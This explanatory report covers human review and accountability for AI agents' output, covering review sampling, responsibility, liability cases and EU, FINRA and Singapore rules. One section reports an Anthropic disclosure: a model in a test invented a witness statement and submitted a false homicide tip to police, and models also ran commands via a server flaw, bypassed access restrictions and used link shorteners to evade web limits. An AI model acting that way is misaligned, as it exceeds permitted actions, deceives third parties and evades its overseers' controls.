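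The targets are less demanding than they sound. Nolla says clinicians had already agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases, so the AI only has to do about as well as before. Even if physicians' true rate of agreement with an AI were only 91%, it would have about a 10% chance of reaching 95% over 100 prescriptions. If 100 patients have no serious adverse events, the rule of three shows only that the rate is probably below 3%. With 500 such patients, the rate is probably below 0.6%.

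Agreement is also a flawed measure of safety, because a physician who approved everything unread would agree with the AI every time. Having two physicians decide independently makes this less likely. But one of the physicians overseeing the pilot is Nolla's chief medical adviser, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend against using reviewers who benefit when the AI's work passes. Planted errors would help show whether a high agreement rate reflected good prescriptions or lenient reviewers.

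The Legion pilot has stricter targets. Physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 renewals, which they check before release, and with more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they check afterwards. The higher standard for the second group makes sense, because errors in it reach patients before a physician checks them.

A company may stay at the first stage for a long time. At Doctronic, every prescription renewal still needed a physician's approval after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. The figure rises to 97% if it includes cases in which only a second physician agreed, but giving the AI a second chance at approval can only raise its score. Physicians also thought that 31% of the cases the AI declined to renew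 were overly cautious escalations.

A single agreement rate counts trivial and dangerous disagreements equally. Doctronic also rated its disagreements by medical risk, and after about three months it had reported none worse than "minor-to-moderate", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The packaging supplier could likewise count clumsy greetings separately from prices announced to the wrong buyer.

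Some critics object to the whole approach. Utah's medical licensing board called for the Doctronic pilot's immediate suspension in April 2026. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) warned that human review in such programmes becomes "episodic rather than continuous". This accurately describes the last stage, and it could be a decisive objection for a dangerous drug. Occasional review may be enough for acne creams or delivery notices, if the organisation goes back to checking everything when the evidence changes.

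The supplier could relax its review one kind of email at a time. For the first month, it might approve every delivery notice before the agent sends it. Staff might then read each notice the morning after it is sent, and eventually read only a sample. The supplier could keep approving every email about a price change indefinitely.

### When to return to full review

Before the supplier reduces review, while nobody yet depends on the time saved, it should decide what would make it return to full review. Utah keeps the option to return to full review in its pilots. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to report agreement rates, complaints and randomly chosen cases every month, and lets the state end the arrangement at any time.

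If the agent makes even one serious error, such as announcing a price by email to the buyer who wants a phone call or revealing one customer's business to another, the supplier should review every email of that kind until it knows the cause. It doesn't need to go back to reading all 200 drafts unless the cause could affect them too.

For less serious errors, the supplier needs to decide how many faulty notices should trigger a return to full review. Suppose it samples 50 delivery notices a month, the usual error rate is 2% and the reviewer catches 60% of errors. If the threshold is two faulty notices found in a month, the supplier will return to full review unnecessarily in about 12% of months. If the error rate jumps to 10%, this threshold will trigger full review within a month 81% of the time. A threshold of three reduces the unnecessary returns to about 2% of months, but a jump to 10%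 then triggers full review within a month only 58% of the time. A month of extra review is a much smaller problem than a month of faulty notices, so the lower threshold is probably better here.

People should also go back to reviewing everything when the agent's work changes, even if the latest sample was perfect. A new model may make different mistakes, and so may the old one with new guidance or access to another system. When a customer's buyer changes, the supplier should check all the agent's emails to that customer until it knows what the new buyer wants.

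Finally, the reviewer may be the problem. BCG suggests comparing how often reviewers reject work with how often the system failed in testing. If a company expects 20% of outputs to be wrong and reviewers flag only 5%, they are catching at most a quarter of the errors, unless the system has improved since the tests. If planted errors confirm that a reviewer misses most mistakes, sending that person more drafts will make things worse. The supplier should give the work to someone else, or cut the number of drafts, before it increases the share it reviews.

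## How do organisations assign responsibility for review?

Many companies haven't decided who is responsible for noticing when a reviewer misses too many errors and giving the work to someone else. PwC's *Human oversight* (2026) presents research by the trade publication CIO.com, in which 93% of decision-makers called human oversight of AI important or critical, but only 7% had it consistently embedded across their organisation. PwC sells advice on the subject, so it benefits if companies feel unprepared.

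When an AI agent makes a flawed decision, responsibility could lie with the developer, the business unit, the IT department or the risk managers. A February 2026 article in the *Harvard Business Review* described this problem as an accountability gap, according to PYMNTS's *Productivity Gains Rise When Companies Pair AI Agents With Strong Oversight*. A company that has not assigned responsibility tends to act only after something goes wrong.

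### Four duties

Someone who is "responsible for the agent" may have any of four duties:

- configuring the agent: choosing its model, written guidance, tools and permissions, and deciding which actions need approval
- approving a draft: deciding that it can take effect as it stands
- answering to the customer: explaining what went wrong, apologising and deciding what to offer
- correcting the cause: finding out why an error happened and changing something so that it doesn't happen again

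In a small firm, one person may do all of these duties. Problems start when a company assigns one duty and assumes the rest are covered. If the packaging supplier's reviewer deletes the same unauthorised discount every week, the reviewer is approving drafts properly, but nobody is correcting the cause.

In 63% of the organisations in PwC's research, the technology function is accountable for decisions that AI supports, though the consequences often fall on other departments. The respondents seem to have been mostly IT leaders, who may be more aware of their own duties than of other people's. Making IT accountable suits technical duties, such as restoring an agent's access to the customer database, but an IT department can't judge whether a buyer deserves a credit.

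PwC also warns against having the person who oversees the technology vouch for its results. Whoever wrote the agent's guidance will probably read its drafts with the same assumptions and may not notice a rule they forgot to include.

### The moral crumple zone

A company can name a responsible person and still treat that person unfairly. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how the person nearest to an accident can take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

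One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A light in the control room showed whether the system had told a valve to close, not whether the valve had closed. The operators believed it was shut, and much of the blame fell on them. A reviewer who reads "I've changed the delivery point" in an agent's draft is in a similar position if nobody has given them access to the order system.

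A company can check whether a reviewer is in a moral crumple zone by asking whether the reviewer has the time, information and authority to refuse. Time is the easiest to check. Two minutes a draft isn't enough to open the customer's notes and the order system. Information includes knowing what an agent tends to get wrong. In PwC's research, 92% of IT leaders were highly confident they could override AI outputs, but only 23% were completely confident that their workforce understood AI's limitations. Authority means the reviewer can hold an email without a manager releasing it anyway or marking them down for the delay.

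The answers to the same questions can also show that a reviewer was at fault. A reviewer made a mistake of their own if they approved the email without reading it despite having ten minutes, the customer's notes on screen and a manager who welcomed questions.

Outsiders can rarely apply this test to a company's account of an accident. In December 2025 an outage affected an Amazon Web Services (AWS) tool that customers use to track their cloud spending. The Financial Times attributed the outage to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. In a post quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*, Amazon replied that the cause was "user error — specifically misconfigured access controls — not AI". GeekWire said the dispute raised the wider question of "who — or what" is responsible when such tools fail.

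"User error" is a fair description if the engineer chose the permissions and could have chosen narrower ones. It is much less fair if the engineer inherited them from a default that someone else set, because then the mistake was in configuring the tool.

### Owners, requesters and approvers

The simplest arrangement is to name an owner for every agent. The owner configures the agent and corrects the causes of its errors, so a reviewer who keeps seeing the same mistake knows whom to tell. OpenAI's Frontier platform gives each agent a unique identity and defined permissions, according to PYMNTS. This helps a company work out which agent did something, but the company also needs to record which person is responsible for that agent. The owner needs the authority to switch the agent off and few enough agents to know what each one does. If the owner doesn't read the agent's drafts, someone else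 still needs to review them.

Another option is to make people responsible for whatever they ask an agent to do, as they would be for a spreadsheet they had made. This suits programming, where colleagues often rely on developers to understand the code they submit. The requester also knows what they wanted, which helps when reviewing the result. But people often delegate work they couldn't do themselves, and then they can't judge the result. Some work also has no requester. For example, the packaging supplier's agent drafts a delivery email whenever an order ships, without anyone asking for each one.

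Sign-off by a subject expert helps when the requester doesn't know enough to check the work. Specialists at PwC Singapore check report drafts in this role, as do designated reviewers at Bank of Singapore. Colleagues may take an expert's sign-off to cover more than the expert checked. For example, the supplier's finance manager may correctly confirm that the new carton price is 88 cents without knowing that this buyer wants a phone call. A sign-off should state what it covers, such as "price and start date only". Experts are also scarce, and if a company sends them every draft, they will soon have too little time to check drafts well enough to reject any.

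A second approver helps if both people check the work carefully and, as with two AI checkers, don't miss the same errors. If each relies on the other and checks less carefully, the gain can disappear. Even if their misses are independent, two reviewers who each catch 37% of errors together find about 60%, the same as one careful reviewer, and use twice as much staff time. If each catches less than 37%, one careful reviewer would find more. The supplier could use the second approver only for cases that the first has no authority to settle, such as a discount, and hide the first person's decision until the second has made theirs.

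### Agent managers and central teams

The *Harvard Business Review* article proposed a new job, agent manager, to supervise agents much as other managers supervise people. An agent manager sets performance targets tied to business results, monitors outputs for accuracy and bias, audits decisions against company policy and oversees retraining when an agent's behaviour drifts. Microsoft's Agent 365 and products from Salesforce already provide dashboards and access controls for this work.

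An agent manager mostly configures agents and corrects the causes of their errors. The main advantage of the role is that the manager has time to supervise agents, because this is their job rather than an extra duty. They can see patterns that no single reviewer would, such as the packaging supplier's agent offering discounts to customers in several accounts. But they won't know that one buyer hates surprises, so account managers still have to approve some drafts and answer to customers. Despite its title, PYMNTS's article doesn't include any measurement of productivity gains from appointing agent managers. Companies can adopt the role without calling the agent an employee, a label that was associated with weaker checking in some of the firms that Wiles and colleagues studied.

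A central team can set rules for every department, such as which actions always need approval and what records to keep. PwC describes three versions: a dedicated centre of excellence, a federated model in which departments share the work, and a mix of the two. A security chief at a geosciences company told the researchers that its departments decide together how to use AI, so that "no single viewpoint dominates". Joint decisions work well for writing policy but poorly for quick approvals, such as whether a particular email can be sent. PwC advises companies to replace shared responsibility with a clear owner at each critical point.

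Central teams can also be slow. Many organisations in PwC's research review their controls on human oversight quarterly or less often. The packaging supplier's agent drafts about 2,600 emails a quarter, so the owner needs the authority to tighten a rule without waiting for the next meeting.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon would require junior and mid-level engineers to get sign-off from more senior engineers for AI-assisted changes. After several outages on Amazon's shopping site, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president for e-commerce services, reportedly wrote that a weekly meeting would introduce new safeguards. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) summarises the report and Amazon's response. Retail Gazette's *Amazon reviews AI processes after website outages disrupt shoppers* adds that internal messages described possible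 extra checks on critical systems as "controlled friction".

Amazon says that reports of new approval rules are false and that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool. In that incident, it says, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and it attributes the damage to systems that let a "user error" spread further than it should have.

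The two accounts also differ on how much AI contributed. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that a document prepared for the meeting first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. The Financial Times saw both versions. The deletion could have been a correction or an attempt to spare the company embarrassment.

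A senior sign-off rule might not have prevented the wiki incident. A senior engineer has the authority to refuse a change and may well know that a procedure is out of date. But if they see only the proposed change and not the page the advice came from, they may find it as plausible as the junior engineer did. Reviewing also takes time, and a few senior engineers can quickly become a bottleneck when everyone else is producing code with AI.

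Amazon says it has fixed the issue and updated its internal guidance. Updating the guidance addresses the cause more directly than requiring another signature would, since an outdated page can mislead every engineer whose tool reads it. If an agent quotes last year's prices, the packaging supplier can likewise ask the sales manager to check every quotation or remove the old price list.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

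On 18 July 2026 one of Anthropic's models invented a witness statement about an unsolved murder and submitted it to the police. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Models had also exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on their web access. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

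Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page had a tip form for an unsolved homicide. The model wrote in the form that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the site gave no description, and it left the contact fields empty.

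The agent's instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, destructive submissions and the entry of personal data, but did not ban submitting forms. Anthropic had not written a rule against sending the police an invented tip, which most employees would not need to be told.

The tip did little harm. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), police found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. But the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

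Nearly all of the delay came before Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that, according to the police, Anthropic told them on 7 October. Anthropic says it told them on 8 October, after completing its technical review. Even if Anthropic had required staff to report incidents within a day, the police would have heard only about a week sooner.

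Finding one bad action in an AI company's logs is difficult. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where Claude had entered other organisations' systems without permission. The original search, which relied on an AI agent, covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. A person working full time would need more than 75 years to read those 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each.

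The larger search found no further incidents as serious as the four already known. Anthropic published that result on 9 September, 19 days before it discovered the police tip, which it considers much less severe. Because the search was for one kind of incident, its result is weak evidence that no other kind has happened.

Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour. It has moved some public evaluations offline or stopped them, and is moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger limits on what they can reach. It is also changing its training, but concedes that training alone is not yet enough. New software blocked all the disclosed cases in tests, though this is weaker evidence about cases that nobody has found yet. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight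 organisation, welcomed the disclosure but said that it showed the need for independent verification.

These changes are mostly to how Anthropic configures its agents and don't depend on a reviewer paying closer attention. The packaging supplier has far fewer messages to search, so someone could check a sample of each day's sent mail the next morning. Recipients can also help detect errors if they know whom to contact. The false tip included no name or contact details, but every email from the supplier's agent should give the name and number of someone who can correct mistakes.

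### What a review record should contain

When an error gets through, a record helps the company to find the cause and to judge whether the reviewer could have caught it. For the delivery email about order 4502, the packaging supplier might keep the following:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Draft and final version | Both texts, with recipients and attachments |
| Sources | The order, the carrier's booking and the customer's notes, as they stood at the time |
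| Edits | Corrected the delivery day, removed the discount and the price, added the plant manager |
| Reviewer | Name, date and time, and how many drafts were waiting |
| Reason for approval | "Carrier confirmed Friday before noon. Account manager will phone about the price." |

The sources matter because they can change after the review. If someone updates the customer's notes on Wednesday, the supplier still needs to know what the reviewer could see on Tuesday and which page the agent relied on. After an incident like Amazon's, a record of this would help a company find everyone else who received advice from the same outdated wiki.

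The reason for approval should name the check the reviewer made. "Looks good" doesn't help anyone investigating a complaint. Writing a useful reason might take 30 seconds per draft, which is 100 minutes a week for all 200 drafts. If the supplier requires reasons only for the 40 riskier drafts, the total falls to 20 minutes. Software can fill in the rest of the approval record.

Nobody should be able to overwrite earlier versions of the record. In the Amazon case, an edit history with a reason for each change would have shown why someone removed the reference to AI. The record should also include the number of drafts waiting for review. Together with the list of sources, this helps managers see whether the named reviewer had a fair chance of finding the error, rather than only whom to blame.

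### One wrongly sent email

Suppose the supplier's account manager is on holiday, and the colleague covering for them approves an email telling the buyer that the price of cartons will rise from 84 to 88 cents. The buyer, who should have had a phone call first, complains within the hour.

The sales manager answers to the customer. The colleague who approved the email doesn't know the buyer and can't authorise a credit. Telling the buyer that the AI made a mistake wouldn't help much, because the buyer's agreement is with the supplier.

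The supervisor then checks the approval record and finds that the colleague had 70 drafts to review in the last two hours of the day, less than two minutes for each. The colleague could not see the customer's notes because only the account manager had permission to open them. The colleague had the authority to stop the email but lacked the time and information to know that they should. Most of the responsibility therefore lies with whoever arranged the holiday cover. The colleague would bear more of it if the notes had been on screen and the queue had been short.

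The sales operations manager, who owns the agent, checks its configuration. The log shows that the agent couldn't open the notes either, for the same reason. The IT department had restricted access to them to protect customers' information. The rule was sensible, but nobody had tested how it would work when staff were on holiday or when an agent did the work. The agent and the reviewer therefore missed the same error, and a second approver with the same permissions would probably have missed it too.

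The owner is also responsible for correcting the cause, but needs IT's help. The owner asks IT to let the agent and any covering reviewer read the notes, and has the mail system hold every email to this buyer that mentions a price. Other customers' rules may have been hidden too, so the owner also searches recent sent mail for breaches that nobody has complained about. The sales manager can apologise that afternoon, but the case should stay open until the mail system has held a test email that mentions a price.

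## What do law and professional rules require?

The packaging supplier can decide whether the reviewer, the agent's owner or the IT department is responsible for a bad email, but this doesn't affect its customers' rights. A buyer who loses money because of the email can bring a claim against the supplier. In some fields the law also specifies who must check a message, when, and what record they must keep.

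### Liability for what an agent tells a customer

The best-known ruling on this is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within the 90 days, and Air Canada refused the reduction.

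The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. To win such a claim, a customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement negligently, the customer reasonably relied on it, and this caused a loss. Moffatt proved all of these. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents or representatives said, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. The link to the correct policy didn't help the airline either, since customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another.

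Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that would have cost C$979.48 at the bereavement rate. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay the difference of C$650.88, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

The ruling has narrow legal force. Business Law Today points out that the ruling isn't a court decision, but calls it a useful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for legal scholars, Hedley (2024) described it as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis of the problem. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the Canadian lawyer Sookman (2024) saw it as an incremental step from earlier law on automated tools that follow a fixed program.

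The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, but did not say what care would have been enough. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so the tribunal had no checks to assess.

Two weeks later, the regional court in Kiel, Germany, reached a similar result. It held a business information website liable for wrongly reporting that a company faced removal from the register for lack of assets. Software had produced the entry without human review, but the operator had chosen to work that way. Neither case involved an agent that negotiates or grants discounts, so both are only indirect evidence of how a court would treat an agent's unauthorised promise.

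Suppose the supplier's agent tells a buyer that an order will arrive on Thursday, but the carrier has booked Friday, and the buyer pays a crew to unload it that day. The buyer's claim would resemble Moffatt's, and a record of careful review would help the supplier show that it wasn't negligent. If the agent instead emails an offer of 5% off, the buyer may argue that the email changed the contract. The supplier's care would matter much less, because an offer can generally bind a company whether or not the company was careful in making it. A buyer who has known for years that only the sales manager grants discounts would have a weaker case.

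A contract term could say that no discount is valid without the sales manager's written approval, but the supplier would have to be able to produce the term. Air Canada lost an argument based on its contract terms because it never gave the tribunal a copy of them.

### Deloitte's refund to the Australian government

A dissatisfied client may be able to recover money without going to court. In 2025 Deloitte Australia delivered a report worth about A$440,000 to the federal employment department, on a computer system that applies penalties to welfare recipients. An academic at the University of Sydney noticed references to works that didn't exist, and the report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed its use of a generative AI model, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said the report's substance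 and recommendations had not changed.

This was a consequence of Deloitte's contract with its client, not a penalty from a regulator or a ruling on what review the law requires. It shows that a client may want money back even when the conclusions still hold. A reviewer can easily check for invented references by looking up the sources.

### Messages from American securities firms

Broker-dealers, the American firms that buy and sell securities for customers or for themselves, have much more specific duties. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body, decides how much review a message needs mainly by who receives it. Rule 2210 defines three types of communication:

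| Type | Recipients | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days | Review under the firm's supervisory procedures, which can focus on the riskier messages |
| Retail communication | More than 25 retail investors within 30 days | Approval by a registered principal before first use, with some exceptions |
| Institutional communication | Institutional investors only, such as banks and insurers | Written procedures for review by a principal. If they don't require review before use, the firm must train staff and check that they comply |

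A registered principal is a supervisor who has passed a qualifying examination. All three types must also meet content standards, such as being fair and not misleading.

An adviser who writes to one client about a fund is sending correspondence, which the firm doesn't have to approve first. But if an AI agent sends much the same paragraph to 40 clients over a month, it passes the threshold of 25, and the firm has probably made a retail communication, even though each email looks personal. A reviewer who sees the emails one at a time wouldn't notice, so the firm would need software to count them.

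FINRA Rule 3110 governs supervision, including the review of correspondence. A principal can delegate that review but remains responsible for it. The record of the review must identify the reviewer, the message, the date and any action the firm took on a significant problem. FINRA says that merely opening a message is not sufficient review.

These rules also apply to messages that AI writes. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) has new material on generative AI, and DLA Piper (2025) quotes its reminder that such tools can trigger rules on supervision, communications, record-keeping and fair dealing. The report doesn't create new obligations, but firms read it as a guide to what examiners will look for. The monitoring practices it describes include keeping logs of prompts and outputs, recording which model version the firm used and when, and having people check regularly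 for errors and bias, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

FINRA's 2026 oversight report covers AI agents for the first time. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda* lists the risks FINRA sees, including agents that act without human sign-off, exceed their intended authority, mishandle sensitive data or leave a trail that is hard to audit. The law firm Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) concludes that a firm's supervision and record-keeping duties change materially once a system can act as well as write. This is a law firm's interpretation, but Rule 3110 supports it. The rule requires a firm to supervise its whole business, not only its messages, so reviewing an agent's emails is not enough if the agent can also place trades.

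The packaging supplier has no principal and no regulator of this kind, but it could still borrow the idea that the number of recipients matters. A wrong sentence in a price announcement to 19 customers does 19 times the damage of the same sentence in an email to one customer, and one review before sending covers all 19.

### Lawyers who rely on AI

American lawyers have a professional duty of competence, and those who manage others must make reasonable efforts to ensure that their lawyers and assistants follow the professional rules. In July 2024, the American Bar Association applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. Lawyers must understand what a tool can and can't do, and the amount of checking needed depends on the tool and the task. A list of ideas for questioning a witness needs less checking than a citation in a court filing. The opinion is advisory, and each state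 sets its own binding rules. In federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal and factual claims.

*Johnson v. Dunn*, a 2025 case in a federal court in Alabama, shows how review can fail even when several lawyers are involved. The law firm Butler Snow was defending the state's former prisons commissioner. While going over a colleague's draft, one of the firm's lawyers asked ChatGPT for supporting cases and added the citations without checking them. Some of the cases did not exist. Neither the colleague, who filed the motions, nor the head of the practice group, whose name was also on them, checked the added citations.

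The judge publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred the matter to the state bar. She did not sanction the firm, which had already warned its lawyers about the risk.

The reviewer introduced the false citations, so checking the original draft would not have caught them. The person who filed the edited version seems to have assumed that a colleague's changes were safe. The packaging supplier faces the same risk when a reviewer asks an AI model to improve an email that somebody has already approved.

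The sanctions also show that the law can hold people responsible for what they sign. The head of the practice group had not used ChatGPT, but that did not excuse them for signing work they hadn't verified. In contrast, a company decides for itself what its internal sign-off means.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal requirement for human oversight, but the requirement covers only systems the Act classifies as high-risk. The Act divides responsibility for that oversight between the provider, which develops a system or puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses the system professionally.

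Article 14 deals mainly with the provider. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, under which a provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
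- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it safely, for example with a stop button

When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for some police and border work.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a company that deploys an AI system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The company must monitor the system, and suspend it if there is reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, as the Act defines it, to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that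 many companies assume an organisation chart is enough to prove oversight. A chart shows who is in charge, but not whether they are trained or can stop the system.

The duty under Article 26 falls on the company. The Commission does not treat employees who work under a company's instructions as separate deployers, so they don't become personally liable under the article by approving an output as reviewers.

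Requiring awareness of automation bias may do little to reduce it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal paper, argues that the Act focuses on providers and so fails to deal properly with design and context as causes of the bias. Awareness doesn't help much if a reviewer has too little time per case, and the deployer decides how many cases are in the queue. However, Article 26 requires "necessary support", which a regulator could read as including enough time.

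Neither article applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product safety law, such as AI in medical devices. A system on the market before the relevant date will generally come under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

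### Why most email agents fall outside the high-risk rules

Annex III lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that the list is exhaustive. Drafting quotations and delivery notices for a packaging company isn't on it. Whether a system falls under the list depends on its purpose, not on how capable the model is or how much an error would cost the customer.

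A system that emails job applicants can therefore be exempt or high-risk, depending on what else it does. A system that only sends applicants a personalised acknowledgement is exempt, because it performs a narrow procedural task and has no influence on who gets the job. A system that scores applicants' answers to decide whom to interview is high-risk. If the supplier's agent read applications, ranked them and drafted the rejections, the Commission would assess the linked steps as one system, so the supplier could not classify it as an email tool based on the last step alone.

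Similarly, an agent that assesses a private person's creditworthiness is normally on the list, but one that sets companies' payment terms by looking only at their accounts is not.

In the Commission's view, human involvement cannot alter what a system is for, and a provider can't change its classification to low-risk simply by requiring someone to approve its output. However, what people do can help show that the system's own task is minor. For example, an agent that improves the wording of a letter a manager has already written may qualify for an exemption, as long as it doesn't change the decision in the letter.

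These guidelines are still a draft. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded expected the Commission to finalise them by the end of 2026 (*Draft High-Risk Guidelines*, 2026). They are also not binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though national regulators will probably follow the Commission.

The duty in Article 4 already covers ordinary email agents. As amended in July 2026, it requires every provider and deployer to take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who use its systems (text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The measures should take account of people's experience and how the company uses AI, but staff don't have to reach any particular level of knowledge. An hour spent showing the supplier's reviewers the agent's typical errors would be a sensible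 start.

### What counts as human review of published text

The AI Act's most detailed description of review is in its transparency rules, which have applied since 2 August 2026. Under Article 50, a company that publishes AI-written text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must label it, unless the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it.

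The European Commission (2026) defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The reviewer must check the facts. Correcting spelling, automated review, merely having an editorial policy, and quick approval without engaging with the content do not count. If an AI system makes a substantive change after sign-off, the exception no longer applies. Under this definition, the motions in *Johnson v. Dunn* would have needed another review after the lawyer added the citations.

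Most of the packaging supplier's writing is outside this rule too, because the Commission does not regard private professional correspondence as published. Ordinary product descriptions are also exempt unless they make claims about health, consumer safety or sustainability. If the agent writes a web page about how well the supplier's cartons break down in compost, the supplier may have to label the page or have somebody who understands composting check it. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

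Article 50 also requires providers to design agents that write to people directly so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) adds that, under the Commission's guidelines, an agent must disclose on whose behalf it is acting. The rule covers two-way exchanges between the AI and a person without a human intermediary. An employee who reads the agent's draft and sends it is probably such an intermediary. If the supplier stopped reviewing drafts and let the agent answer customers itself, it would need a system that tells customers they are dealing with AI.

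### Decisions about individuals under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing somebody a loan or a job can qualify, but sending a company a delivery notice does not. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person normally has the right to have a human intervene, to give their own view and to contest the result.

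A decision falls outside Article 22 if a person really takes part in making it. European data protection authorities said in 2018 that this involvement must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee clicks "approve" on every refusal without opening the file, the decision is still solely automated in law. The experiments on catch rates suggest that token review is a realistic worry even when reviewers mean to do the job properly.

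The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated how likely a person was to repay a debt, and banks decided whether to lend. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. An organisation therefore can't rely on having a human at the last step if the outcome was largely settled before the case reached them.

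Meaningful human review can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but a recruitment system stays in the AI Act's high-risk category even with such review. A company that has people carefully review an AI system's rankings of job applicants may therefore satisfy the GDPR and will still have to comply with the AI Act from December 2027.

If a company's reviewers never change anything, even in cases with planted errors, it will struggle to argue that they decide.

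### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore has issued guidance rather than new legal obligations. The government launched IMDA's framework for AI agents at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The law firm CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes it as a best-practice guide. Ignoring the framework is not itself illegal, but companies must still follow ordinary contract and data protection law.

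Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* summarises the framework's four steps: assessing the risks and limiting the agent's powers, making people accountable at critical points, applying technical controls throughout the agent's life, and using transparency and training to help users act responsibly.

This is more useful for an email agent than Articles 14 and 26 because it was written for agents and applies whether or not the system is high-risk. It recommends approval before irreversible actions such as sending messages, which addresses the packaging supplier's problem, but nobody checks whether companies follow it.

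### What the rules ask of a reviewer

The binding rules differ most on timing and records:

| Rule | Competence | Authority | Timing | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA, retail communications | Registered principal | Approve or refuse | Before first use, with exceptions | The approving principal and the date |
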